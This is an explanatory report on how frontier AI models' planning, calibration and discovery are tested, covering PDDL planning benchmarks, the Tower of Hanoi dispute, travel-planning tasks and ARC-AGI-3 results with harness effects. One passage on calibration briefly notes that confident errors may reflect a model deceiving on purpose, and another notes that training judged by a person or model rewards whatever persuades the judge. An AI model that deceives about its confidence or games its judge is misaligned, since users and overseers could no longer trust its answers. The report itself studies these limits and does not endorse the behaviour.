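# Open-ended planning, calibrated confidence and novel discovery in frontier AI: how each is tested and what the tests show

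## What is being claimed, and how today's reasoning models work

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. Nearly all of them are large language models, which *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) describes as systems trained "to predict subsequent tokens from prior context" (a token is a word or a piece of one). Since late 2024 the leading ones have been reasoning models, which are also trained to write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. They write working software and prove hard theorems. Critics say they still plan poorly when nobody has fixed the goal or the rules, misjudge how likely they are to be right, and only rearrange old ideas. Some of the people who build them agree, at least in part.

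People often make these complaints so loosely that no test result could settle them, so a careful version is worth having.

### A careful version of the claim

*Understanding AI Trajectories* (Heitmann, Hinrichsen and colleagues, 2025) identifies eight limitations that stood between the AI systems of September 2025 and a system that could automate most cognitive labour. It was produced by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies advanced AI and its risks. The list is based on a literature review, interviews with experts inside and outside the institute, and a workshop with its research staff.

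AISI's summary *Mapping the limitations of current AI systems* (23 October 2025) begins with tasks that are hard to verify. Models already matched human experts in parts of mathematics and coding, where answers are easy to check, but lagged elsewhere. They also "often appear confidently wrong", which suggests to AISI that they have little awareness of the limits of their knowledge. Most of the people AISI interviewed agreed that models failed to produce original insights of scientific value. Agents built to write scientific papers had mostly recycled existing ideas or pursued uninteresting hypotheses.

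That summary splits planning across three headings instead of giving it its own: hard-to-verify work (strategic decisions whose results take years to show); tasks that take people a long time; and messy environments, where a worker has to set priorities and deal with surprises. This is one reason people keep repeating the same arguments about whether AI "can plan" without settling them.

AISI mostly interviewed experts who think that scaling, which means training and running much the same kind of model with more computing power, will be enough to reach human-level generality. Other experts expect to need a new paradigm, and AISI warns that its report does not represent the full range of expert opinion. People who expect the current approach to succeed have little motive to invent faults in it, so their agreement that original insight is an obstacle carries some weight. But they expected the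 obstacles they listed to be overcome, so the report is not evidence of a permanent limit.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, is a little more doubtful. In an interview with Big Technology, he said that "one or two more big breakthroughs" may be needed, including better long-term reasoning and planning. He was blunter at a summit in Delhi in February 2026, where he made the remark quoted in the title of New Kerala's *"Today's AI cannot make long-term coherent plans," says DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis* (2026).

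Claims of this kind go out of date quickly. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) recalls that earlier in 2026 people could still suggest that AI was solving open problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős only because no human had tried them, and by the autumn an AI system had solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. The objection about novelty has since narrowed. Patel quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who grants that AI is starting to automate mathematical proof but sees "very little evidence that they can ask powerful questions" or open up profound new fields. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem *without* being able to ask powerful questions. Both men can be right, and they seem to disagree mainly about whether AI's success at proof matters more than its apparent inability to ask such questions.

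### How developers make a reasoning model

In pretraining, the first stage, a developer runs an enormous body of text and code through a neural network, a large mathematical function with many billions of adjustable numbers called weights. At each position, the network outputs a probability for every token that might come next. The developer's software then computes a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the token that did come next. The penalty is about 0.7 for a probability of 0.5 and about 4.6 for a probability of 0.01. The software adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the penalty, and repeats this over trillions of tokens.

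To predict text well, a network must learn a great deal of grammar, fact and method. But the training penalty doesn't distinguish a true continuation from a merely likely one. Developers usually then train the network on examples of good answers and on people's ratings of its answers, which turns it from a text predictor into an assistant.

The next stage is reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. The reward is verifiable, meaning that a program can compute it. The model writes, say, sixteen separate attempts at a problem, each with its own chain of steps. A program marks each attempt, for example by comparing the final number with a known answer, running the model's code against tests, or passing a proof to Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a mathematical argument. Each attempt earns 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails.

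In one common variant, the software subtracts the average reward for that problem from each attempt's reward. If four of the sixteen pass, the average is 0.25, so each success counts +0.75 and each failure −0.25. The software then adjusts the weights to make the successful chains more probable and the failed ones less so. Nobody has to write out the right reasoning. If attempts that try a small case first or recheck a step pass more often, the model learns to do those things more often.

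If all sixteen attempts fail, or all sixteen pass, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. The method needs many problems that the model can solve only some of the time, each with a checker that is hard to fool.

The finished model can then work as an agent, repeatedly issuing a command, seeing the result and deciding on the next one. The software around it, called the harness, supplies its tools, its instructions and any memory of earlier steps. The harness can greatly change a result. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, with its weights unchanged, tripled its score on a set of puzzle games when the harness kept the model's earlier reasoning from one move to the next and used compaction, which condenses the older part of a long record. EconoTimes (2026) reported in October that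 its successor, GPT-6 Astra, scored 62.7% on those games in one test setup and 99.9% in another. A score therefore reflects both the model and the harness, and when a model seems unable to do a task, its memory settings may be the reason.

### Why checkable work comes first

AISI points out that researchers can more easily produce a robust reward signal, and use it to push performance further, when a correct solution is easy to recognise. A test suite can check code in seconds, and a training run can use millions of such checks. When a company decides which market to enter, the consequences may take years to appear, and even then nobody can say for certain which decision caused them. Nor can anyone run the same company repeatedly from the same starting point. A human judge or a second model can replace the automatic check, but the training then favours whatever persuades the judge.

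Big ideas in science take the longest to check. One chapter of Patel's June 2026 interview with Grant Sanderson, who runs the mathematics channel 3Blue1Brown, has a heading to the effect that a conceptual breakthrough can take a century to verify. Patel concedes that even in mathematics, the best-checked subject, progress has leaned towards tasks like finding counterexamples and away from building new theories.

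In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) argues that skill at checkable work carries over to other work. He points out that developers first got reasoning models working on high-school mathematics and simple coding problems, and the models turned out to be useful across many fields. Patel is answering an objection from Cindy Wu, who thinks most of the work is turning a fuzzy aim into a measure that a model can improve on without gaming it. Patel concedes a good deal about current models, remarking that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but cannot be his video editor.

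If the models are held back by how hard their work is to check, they should be weaker where checking is harder and improve wherever someone builds a better checker. A rival explanation is that they cannot generalise far from what they were trained on. *Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs*, an essay about the models of early 2025, argues for this explanation from a collection of failures on tasks that a schoolchild could manage. The essay adds that later models passing the same tasks would not count as evidence against it, since developers could train on them. That is a fair worry about any published puzzle, but it means the claim needs a definition broader than a list of puzzles, or no result could count against it.

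### Planning, calibration and discovery, defined for testing

Planning means choosing a sequence of actions to reach a goal. Planning tasks differ a lot in how much the planner knows at the start.

In a fully specified world, the planner has the starting position, the legal moves and the goal, so a program can check any plan. *Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs* describes one such task, in which six pieces on a three-by-three grid must be slid into a new arrangement in as few moves as possible. Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced an illegal move, even though it had supposedly double-checked its solution several times in its chain of thought. GPT-4.5 gave 30 moves as the minimum, but an ordinary solver found a solution in 15. When Claude was first asked how to approach such puzzles in general and then given the puzzle, it wrote and ran a short program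 that found the 15-move solution. Whether Claude appeared able to plan depended on whether it wrote code, so a test of planning has to state whether code is allowed.

In an unknown world, the agent doesn't know the rules and may not know the goal. The games in ARC-AGI-3 are an example. *Leaderboard*, from ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, describes it as a challenge to "adapt on the fly to novel interactive environments". The agent gets no instructions, so it has to try moves to learn what they do, and work out what counts as winning, before it can plan in the ordinary sense. An examiner can still score the result because the game's designers know the goal.

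Choosing what to pursue is harder to examine because nobody knows the right answer. A research director deciding which problem deserves five years of work has no hidden win condition to discover. Success or failure at sliding puzzles is little evidence of how well a system can make such choices. Hassabis's remark about long-term coherent plans, taken on its own, could refer to any of these jobs, though "long-term" and "coherent" suggest he meant staying on course over a long stretch of work, which any of them can require.

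Calibration is the agreement between the probabilities a model states and how often its claims turn out to be true. It is separate from accuracy. Suppose one model gets 90 questions out of 100 right and attaches 99% confidence to every answer, while another gets 60 right and attaches 60% to every answer. The second model is much less accurate but perfectly calibrated. It is still not much help, because a user who sees "60%" on every answer cannot tell which forty are wrong. It lacks discrimination, the ability to give higher confidence to right answers than to wrong ones. "Confidently wrong" could describe a failure of either calibration or discrimination, and the remedies differ. A developer can correct confidence that is uniformly too high with a simple adjustment, but that kind of adjustment won't help if the confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. AISI adds that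 confident errors may not reveal a limit of ability, because training may have rewarded confident claims or the model may be deceiving on purpose.

Tests of discovery need to distinguish results that are new to the model, meaning its training data did not contain them, from results that are new to the world, meaning nobody had them before. A student who rediscovers one of Euler's theorems has shown real ability but added nothing to mathematics. It is also easy to produce something new to the world that no one would call a discovery, such as the product of two random forty-digit numbers, which has probably never appeared anywhere. So evaluators also have to check whether a result was worth having.

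A critic who says that models "only recombine" is making a claim about how they produce results, which is by joining ideas or methods that already exist. The critic may be right about that, but whether the results are new is a separate question, because a recombined result can still be new to the world and important. According to Patel, a good part of AI's recent success in mathematics consists of matching up ideas from fields whose specialists seldom read each other's work.

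*'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026) describes Hassabis's Einstein Test, in which a system is trained only on knowledge available up to 1911 to see whether it derives general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. The theory would be new to the model, but its value is undisputed, so examiners could judge the result without waiting to learn whether it matters. Hassabis also holds, according to heise's *Google DeepMind CEO*, that solving a conjecture is not enough and that AI would have to come up with groundbreaking conjectures itself. By that standard, the complaints about novelty and planning overlap, because both concern the ability to choose a question worth years of work.

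### Contamination and the knowledge cutoff

Contamination, the presence of test questions or their answers in a model's training data, can undermine all of these tests. It lets a model reproduce a published plan without doing any planning. It can also make a model look well calibrated on questions it has memorised, or make a result from a forgotten 1970s paper look like a discovery. Pretraining uses so much text that developers may not know what it contains.

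The usual defence relies on the knowledge cutoff, the date when a model's training data ends. An answer that didn't exist until after that date cannot have leaked into training, so forecasting questions and freshly written problems make good tests. The Einstein Test applies the same idea with a cutoff more than a century ago, and a single page of later physics in the training text would invalidate it. A cutoff limits only what the weights contain, so an agent whose harness includes web search can still look up what happened last week.

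Another defence is to write a new test and keep it private. A commenter on *Current Limitations of LLMs* (2026) imagines inventing a video game, keeping it out of the training data, and letting people practise it for hundreds of hours. The commenter says it would obviously be unfair to compare those people with a model that had never seen the game. The same problem arises well beyond games, because a secret test shows what a model can do without preparation, while the human scores used for comparison often come from people who prepared extensively.

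## Testing plans that a program can check

Researchers in automated planning had a strict test for plans long before anyone tried it on a language model. They describe a small world in a formal language and ask for a list of actions that reaches a stated goal. A program then checks the plan by replaying the actions one at a time, so no human has to judge it. The test covers only planning in a fully specified world. Language models went from solving none of the problems to rivalling the best specialised software in about four years.

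### How the check works

The usual formal language is PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. A PDDL description comes in two files. The domain file defines the types of object, the facts that can be true of them, and the actions. Every action has preconditions, which must be true before it can happen, and effects, which are the facts it makes true or false. The task file lists the objects, the facts that are true at the start, and the goal.

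Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, introduce the language with a truck that has to deliver a package from Paris to London. In a simple version of that world, driving looks like this:

```
(:action drive
  :parameters (?t - truck ?from ?to - city)
  :precondition (and (at ?t ?from) (connected ?from ?to))
  :effect (and (at ?t ?to) (not (at ?t ?from))))
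```

The words that begin with a question mark are placeholders for a truck and two cities. The truck can drive if it is in the first city and a road connects that city to the second. Afterwards it is in the second city and no longer in the first. Loading requires the package and the truck to be in the same city, and unloading requires the package to be in the truck. At the start the package and the truck are in Paris, and the goal is for the package to be in London.

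The validator keeps a list of everything that is currently true. It checks each action's preconditions against the list and, if they hold, updates the list with the action's effects and goes to the next action.

| Step | Action | Preconditions | Effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Load the package in Paris | Package in Paris, truck in Paris | Package in truck, no longer in Paris |
| 2 | Drive from Paris to London | Truck in Paris, road from Paris to London | Truck in London, no longer in Paris |
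| 3 | Unload the package in London | Package in truck, truck in London | Package in London, no longer in truck |

After step 3 the goal is on the list, so the plan is valid. Now suppose a model answers "drive to London, load the package, unload the package". The drive is legal, but the validator rejects the plan at step 2 because loading in London requires a package in London, and the list still has it in Paris. A plan that loads, drives and then stops contains only legal actions, but it fails because the package is still in the truck and the goal isn't met.

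*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miró López-Feliu et al., 2026) gives the general definition of a valid plan. Let s₀ be the starting state and γ(s, a) the state that results from taking action a in state s, which is undefined if a's preconditions don't hold in s. A plan a₁, …, a_T is valid if every sₜ = γ(sₜ₋₁, aₜ) is defined and the last state, s_T, satisfies the goal. The score is usually the number of tasks for which the model produces a valid plan. Most tests of language models accept a valid plan of any length, since requiring the shortest one makes the problem much harder.

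### The argument that language models cannot plan

Karthik Valmeekam, Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues began testing language models this way in 2022 and built the PlanBench benchmark to do it. Its best-known tasks come from Blocksworld, where the planner rearranges stacks of blocks one block at a time. The models' plans often looked plausible but failed validation, especially when the researchers disguised the names of the actions and objects.

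Follow-up work by the same group, summarised by Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues, tested some easy remedies. Asking a model to reason step by step helped in Blocksworld only when the prompts were written narrowly for that problem. Asking a model to criticise its own plans made them worse, whereas feedback from a sound external checker made them better. In a 2024 position paper, Kambhampati and colleagues concluded that language models can't plan but can help with planning by proposing candidate plans for a separate verifier to accept or reject. OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, did much better later that year but was still unreliable on larger or disguised problems.

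This was an accurate description of the models of the time and, if anything, too favorable. According to Corrêa and colleagues, PlanBench's Blocksworld tasks have at most five blocks and need at most sixteen steps.

### Apple's puzzles and the replies

In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple renewed the argument in *The Illusion of Thinking*. They wrote simulators for four puzzles and made the puzzles larger until the models failed. In Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of n disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. This takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. In River Crossing, n actors and their n agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is present. The other two puzzles were a checkers-jumping game and a version of Blocksworld.

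The team ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's models with and without reasoning, and OpenAI's o3-mini, with 25 attempts at each puzzle size. On the smallest puzzles, the models without reasoning matched or beat the reasoning models. Reasoning helped on medium-sized puzzles, but on larger ones every model's accuracy fell to about zero. In Tower of Hanoi that happened at around eight disks, which need 255 moves, and the first error typically came near move 50. As the puzzles approached the size where accuracy collapsed, the reasoning models also began to write shorter chains of thought, leaving most of their 64,000-token allowance unused. Pasting the solution algorithm into the prompt made almost no difference, which is probably the most damaging finding, since following an algorithm should be easier than devising one.

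Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied within days, in a comment that credits Claude Opus with most of the writing. One objection was simply correct. With a boat that holds three, River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs, and Apple had scored the models zero for failing to find one. (That doesn't rescue Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which also failed with three pairs, where an eleven-move solution exists.)

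Lawsen's objection about output limits is weaker. The full solution for eight disks takes about 2,550 tokens at Lawsen's estimate of ten tokens per move, and a 64,000-token limit would be reached only at twelve or thirteen disks. Lawsen concedes that the collapse came well before this and suggests that the models deliberately stopped early, citing an output in which a model said it would stop to avoid making the answer too long. Some of them surely did, but stopping early doesn't by itself cause an error around the fiftieth move.

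Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with fifteen disks, and reports very high accuracy from an admittedly small number of trials. So the models knew the method, which is standard in programming textbooks. Apple had tested whether they could carry it out by writing out every move themselves.

*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal et al., 2025) resolved much of the dispute by repeating the tests with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Given only solvable River Crossing puzzles, the model reliably solved some with 100 pairs. It struggled with small, tightly constrained puzzles that had four or five pairs and a boat for three. In Tower of Hanoi, the model had to give only a few moves at a time, so the length of the answer could not explain its failures, but it still failed at about eight disks. Two copies of the model working in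 dialogue did worse than one and often moved disks back and forth endlessly.

Much of the Hanoi failure may come from occasional errors adding up. A model that gets each token right 99.9% of the time will write 2,550 tokens without an error in only about 8% of attempts. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a harness designed to address this problem. It uses a separate model call for each move, discards answers that show signs of error, and keeps sampling until one answer leads the others by a set number of votes. Language models using this harness solved the twenty-disk puzzle, which takes over a million moves, without a mistake.

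A rough calculation shows why voting is so effective. If a single vote is right 99% of the time, votes are independent, and there is only one possible wrong answer, requiring a lead of k votes leaves an error rate of about (1/99)ᵏ per step. With a lead of three, that rate is about one in a million, and the whole puzzle is solved without an error roughly a third of the time. A lead of four raises that to about 99% of the time. Errors that a few extra votes can remove are poor evidence of a fundamental limit on reasoning, even though real errors are not fully independent and the harness's designers had already decided how to divide the task.

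### Frontier models against competition-winning planners

Corrêa and colleagues tested models on much harder PDDL tasks. They generated 45 new tasks in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, 360 in all, so that no model could have seen the answers in training. The domains include robots painting floor tiles, a kitchen making sandwiches for children with allergies, and the box-pushing game Sokoban. Some Blocksworld tasks have hundreds of blocks and require plans of more than a thousand steps.

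Each model received the PDDL files, two worked examples from other domains and a checklist of common mistakes. It had one attempt per task and no tools, so it couldn't write a program to search for a plan. VAL, the standard validator, checked every plan. For comparison, three classical planners, programs that search systematically through possible action sequences, had 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per task. The strongest was Scorpion Maidu, which had won one of the competition's tracks.

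The study first appeared in 2025, and its current version includes Gemini 3.1 Pro, a 2026 model. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 tasks, while the planner Scorpion Maidu solved 234. GPT-5 solved 205, about as many as LAMA, an older planner that is a common baseline. GPT-4.1 solved 20 and GPT-3.5 solved none. GPT-5 also produced a valid plan of 1,729 steps for an elevator task, which is evidence against the idea that these models lose track of a plan after fifty moves.

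The table gives the number of tasks solved out of 45. "Renamed" is a second version of each task, in which random strings replace all the names.

| Domain | Scorpion Maidu | GPT-5 | GPT-5, renamed | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, renamed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 29 | 21 | 12 | 34 | 31 |
| Childsnack (sandwiches) | 23 | 38 | 33 | 44 | 40 |
| Floortile (painting) | 21 | 10 | 3 | 25 | 18 |
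| Miconic (elevator) | 45 | 35 | 28 | 36 | 35 |
| Rovers (planetary vehicles) | 31 | 14 | 10 | 16 | 15 |
| Sokoban | 22 | 15 | 7 | 15 | 14 |
| Spanner (tightening nuts) | 30 | 45 | 38 | 45 | 44 |
| Transport (deliveries) | 33 | 27 | 21 | 30 | 34 |
| Total | 234 | 205 | 152 | 245 | 231 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro's overall win over Scorpion Maidu depends on the choice of domains. Gemini lost in four of the eight, badly in Rovers, and made up the difference mostly in Childsnack and Spanner, where plans repeat the same few actions many times. A different selection could easily have reversed the order, so it seems fair to call Gemini competitive with the best planners, but not better in general.

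The renamed tasks test whether a model is planning or relying on what it knows about trucks and sandwiches. They replace words such as "drive", "truck" and "Paris" with random strings but keep the same structure and solutions. A classical planner never uses the words' meanings, so its score cannot change, but a model that guesses from them should do much worse. GPT-5 fell from 205 solved tasks to 152, DeepSeek-R1 from 157 to 93, and GPT-4.1 from 20 to 0. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell only from 245 to 231.

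Corrêa and colleagues read the reasoning that Google's models expose and found that Gemini 3.1 Pro often identified a famous domain from its structure alone. It did this consistently for Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport, and never for the other four. Its score fell by seven tasks in both groups, from 104 to 97 in the recognised domains and from 141 to 134 in the unrecognised ones. If recognition were propping up the score, the unrecognised domains should have shown the larger drop. Contamination can't be ruled out entirely, but it doesn't explain most of the score.

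Wording still strongly affects weaker set-ups. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) renamed Blocksworld's predicates a few at a time. The share of valid plans fell from 67.5% to 40.0%, and the model never declined to answer. But the researchers capped its output at 2,048 tokens, which leaves little room for reasoning. In the Corrêa study, Gemini 3.1 Pro used far more reasoning tokens on the renamed tasks and sometimes hit its limit of 65,536.

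*ACPBench Hard* is harder to reconcile with these results. It breaks planning into component questions, such as which actions are possible in a given state, and has a validator for each kind of answer. With few exceptions, the models tested scored below 65%, and they did poorly even on the basic task of listing possible actions. This may be partly because a planner needs only one useful legal action at each step and can succeed without being able to list them all.

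Planning with a language model takes far more computing resources than classical planning. A classical planner runs on one processor core and typically finishes within seconds, while DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 GiB of graphics-processor memory. Corrêa and colleagues say the two approaches differ in energy use by orders of magnitude. Classical planners are also still clearly better when the task demands the shortest plan. For these reasons, a classical planner is the better choice for anyone who already has a PDDL file.

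### Adding constraints, lookups and broken tools

A PDDL file contains every fact the planner needs. Newer benchmarks require the planner to gather information first, as people planning a trip have to look up train times, but a program can still check the answer.

*DeepPlanning* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), published in January by Alibaba's Qwen team, contains 120 travel tasks and 120 shopping tasks. In the travel tasks, the agent queries databases of flights, hotels, restaurants and attractions, and writes a minute-by-minute schedule with costs. It can discover some obstacles only by querying, such as an attraction that is closed on the planned day. In the shopping tasks, a coupon rule may make a basket that looks more expensive the cheapest. The designers adjusted the data so that each task has exactly one best solution.

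GPT-5.2 at high reasoning effort scored highest, with 44.6% of tasks fully correct on average, compared with 4.5% when reasoning was switched off. On travel tasks it scored 88.5% on feasibility and met all the user's stated wishes 83.3% of the time, but only 35.0% of its itineraries were fully correct. Most of that gap comes from having to pass many checks at once. The feasibility score averages eight separate checks, and a model that passed each one independently 88.5% of the time would pass all eight in 38% of tasks, and would pass all eight and meet the user's wishes in 31%. For Claude 4.5 Opus with reasoning, the same calculation gives 11%, while its actual score was 22.7%. The plans fail often enough to be a practical problem. Zhang and colleagues take gaps like GPT-5.2's as a sign that agents struggle to combine correct pieces into a coherent whole, but these numbers don't point to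 a special weakness in global planning.

*PlanBench-XL* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, June 2026) focuses on how agents perform when tools fail. It shares little with PlanBench except the name. An agent has to answer each of 327 retail queries by finding and combining tools from a library of 1,665, and it sees only the few tools that a search returns. GPT-5.4 answered 51.90% of the queries correctly when no tools were blocked. The researchers then blocked tools on the obvious routes to an answer, always leaving at least one route open. In the harshest setting, where only the longest detour remained, GPT-5.4 scored 11.36%.

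Agents performed worst when a tool failed without an error message. For example, a blocked tool might return "tuna" as the status of a refund, which would presumably make a person stop. Real software often fails silently too, though seldom as absurdly as in this synthetic library.

Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues tested how having to look things up and act affects planning. They wrote 50 tasks in ordinary prose, each with a hidden PDDL model behind it. In one condition, the system read the full description and returned a whole plan. In the other, an agent worked through tools, could inspect the world at any time, and failed immediately if it attempted an impossible action. Given enough calls, the agent should never do worse, because it can fetch the description, make a full plan and then carry it out. But the best configuration solved 78% of the solvable tasks when planning in advance and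 at most 40% when acting. Agents mostly changed the world without checking its state first, and impossible actions ended most of the failed runs. The four models included small, old ones such as Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, so the percentages don't indicate how well frontier models would do. The comparison between conditions is more useful, because the gap comes from how the agents behaved rather than from the difficulty of the tasks.

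*LongCoT*, which Motwani and colleagues released in April 2026, requires no lookups and tests only whether a model can sustain long reasoning. Its 2,500 problems cover chemistry, mathematics, computer science, chess and logic, and each has a short question and a checkable answer. A frontier model can manage any single step, but solving a problem takes many interdependent steps that together can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens. At release, GPT-5.2 scored 9.8% and Gemini 3 Pro 6.1%.

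Later runs raised the score without a new model. In *A Mini Exercise on the Mismanaged Geniuses Hypothesis (RLMs on LongCoT)*, Zhang and Khattab used an easier 500-problem version of the benchmark, on which GPT-5.2 alone scores 38.7%. When they put the model in a harness that lets it write code and pass sub-problems to copies of itself, the total rose to 50.6%. Chess went from 36.6% to 93.0%, since code can search through positions, but mathematics fell from 26.0% to 5.6%, largely because the model kept trying brute force until it ran out of time. They then had Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, read the failed runs and write a page of advice, and the total reached 65.6%.

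That last figure is flattering, because the advice came from runs on the same problems, and Zhang and Khattab were testing their own harness. But similar advice did not help GPT-5.2 without the harness. The model could apparently work out how to split a problem up but could not keep track of the parts in a single chain of thought. This looks like a real limit of GPT-5.2 working alone, and one that the right software greatly reduces. GPT-5.2 is also older than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, whose ARC-AGI-3 scores were described earlier, so none of these figures shows what the best models could do in December 2026.

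### Who writes the goal

A model that passes the Corrêa test can track hundreds of facts over hundreds of steps, without code and sometimes without meaningful names to help. Open-ended work also needs that ability, which some people said in 2023 that language models lacked. That is no longer true. But in all these tests, someone had already written down what counts as success and, in the PDDL tests, which facts and actions exist.

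Models can do part of that writing. Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026), in *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, asked six models to turn video-game testers' informal requests into formal goals. All six were right more than 92% of the time, and Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 96%. The testers knew what they wanted, though, and the game's rules were already in PDDL. Some errors came from ambiguous requests, which a translator can't resolve without asking what the person meant.

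Choosing a goal also requires recognising when it can't be reached, and systems did this poorly in the few available tests. Ten of the 50 tasks that Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues wrote have no solution. The systems they tested recognised this in fewer than 10% of episodes, although they were always allowed to answer that a task was impossible. An early version of o1 had correctly identified 27% of impossible Blocksworld problems. Newer models may well do better, but a count of solved tasks wouldn't show it, because it leaves out correct reports that a task can't be done.

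## Testing planning in unfamiliar and long-running environments

Players of ARC-AGI-3, the set of puzzle games that ARC Prize launched in March 2026, are not told what each action does or what the goal is, whereas a PDDL file specifies both for the planner. Every frontier model scored below 1% at launch, but by November the best had reached 100%. The rise came partly from better models and partly from changes to the software around them.

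### How the games and the score work

On each turn of an ARC-AGI-3 game, the agent receives a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and a list of legal actions (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*). The agent isn't even told which cells form an object. The benchmark has 135 games, each with several levels. ARC Prize has published 25 of them and takes its official scores from a "semi-private" set.

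ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* lists four abilities that the games test: exploration, modelling, goal-setting, and planning and execution. The public game cd82 requires all four. The player has to copy a pattern by turning a bucket and dipping it in paint. Exploration is pressing buttons and finding that one turns the bucket and another dips it. Modelling is working out that the bucket's orientation decides which side takes the paint. Goal-setting is guessing that the pattern in the top left corner is the one to copy. The player needs all three to plan a sequence of turns and dips, and to change it if something unexpected happens.

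The human comparison comes from ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, a study of 458 members of the public who played in 90-minute sessions at a test centre in San Francisco. Each person had one attempt at each game. ARC Prize revised or dropped games that were too hard, and each remaining game was beaten by at least two people. ARC Prize describes the benchmark as "100% solvable by humans", which is true in that sense, but people finished only 145 of 342 recorded attempts (42%) at the 25 public games. All ten people who played the easiest game finished it, and only two of fourteen finished one of the hardest.

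The score depends on whether an agent wins and how many actions it uses. ARC Prize counts only actions that affect the game, so an agent isn't penalized for reasoning at length before a move. If h is the human baseline for a level and the agent takes a actions, the level score is (h/a)². With a baseline of 10 actions, an agent that takes 20 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. Level scores are capped at 115% so that one unusually efficient level doesn't dominate the total.

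Each game's score is a weighted average of its level scores, in which level 1 has weight 1, level 2 has weight 2, and so on. An agent that completes only the first four levels of a five-level game can score at most (1 + 2 + 3 + 4)/15, or 66.7%. The total score is the average over all games.

Low scores are therefore hard to interpret. A model that finished every level using twice the human number of actions would score 25%, and one that cleared only the first level of each game would score almost nothing. OpenAI estimates from the game logs that the average human tester would score 48%.

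The baseline was originally the second-best player on each level. ARC Prize later changed it to the median player among those who completed the level, because one lucky run could set an unreasonable standard. It also raised the cap on each level's score from 100% to 115%. ARC Prize estimated the effect of these changes at about half a percentage point, at a time when models scored close to zero. The effect could be larger for a high-scoring model, which can now make up for a slow level with a fast one.

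### What went wrong in the spring

On ARC-AGI-3, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* covers 160 replays. Coding agents compared each model's reasoning with a written solution, and people checked the findings.

The most common problem was that the models identified what an action did but didn't turn it into a rule. In cd82, Opus 4.7 had identified by its fourth move that one button turned the container, and by its sixth it had observed another apply paint. It never combined these two findings, and it scored zero.

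The models also mistook the games for ones they knew. They described unfamiliar mechanics as Tetris, Frogger, Sokoban or Breakout, and wasted moves testing the rules of the wrong game. The third pattern ARC Prize identified was success for the wrong reason. In a game called ka59, Opus 4.7 cleared the first level in 37 actions while wrongly believing that a click teleported its character. The mistake didn't matter on that level, but the second level required the player to push and match shapes. Opus kept clicking on targets and never recovered.

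The two models failed in different ways. Opus 4.7 tended to settle on a theory quickly and stick to it even when it was wrong. GPT-5.5 often stated the right idea among several others without committing to it.

ARC Prize's standard harness may explain part of GPT-5.5's indecision. OpenAI found that the harness deleted a model's private reasoning after every action, leaving only its past moves and some brief notes. Once this record passed 175,000 characters, the harness dropped the oldest part too. Without its earlier reasoning, a model might well reconsider every question on every turn. This explanation is less convincing for Opus 4.7, which stuck with bad ideas for too long.

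### Separating the model from the harness

The harness's effect is clearest for GPT-5.6 Sol, because several groups ran it on the same 25 public games. It scored 13.3% in the standard harness and 38.3% with OpenAI's two settings, retained reasoning and compaction. Zeng and colleagues then built a harness called Schema, in which the model writes each game's rules as a program, checks the program against everything that has happened so far, and uses it to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% with Schema. That score is somewhat inflated because they used a higher reasoning setting to rerun any game that scored below 80 and kept the better result, but the reruns can't account for most of the increase from 13.3%.

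The Decoder reported that ARC Prize defended its standard harness by arguing that a comparison is fair only if every model has the same settings. Since September, ARC Prize has reported results for both the Standard harness, in which a model carries forward only the notes it writes, and the Provider Adapter, which adds retained reasoning and compaction.

| Date (2026) | Model | Score | Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
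| Spring | Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.18% | Standard |
| Spring | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | Standard |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% | Standard |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% | Standard |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | Standard |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% | Provider Adapter |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.72% | Not stated |
| 10 November | Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.09% | Not stated |
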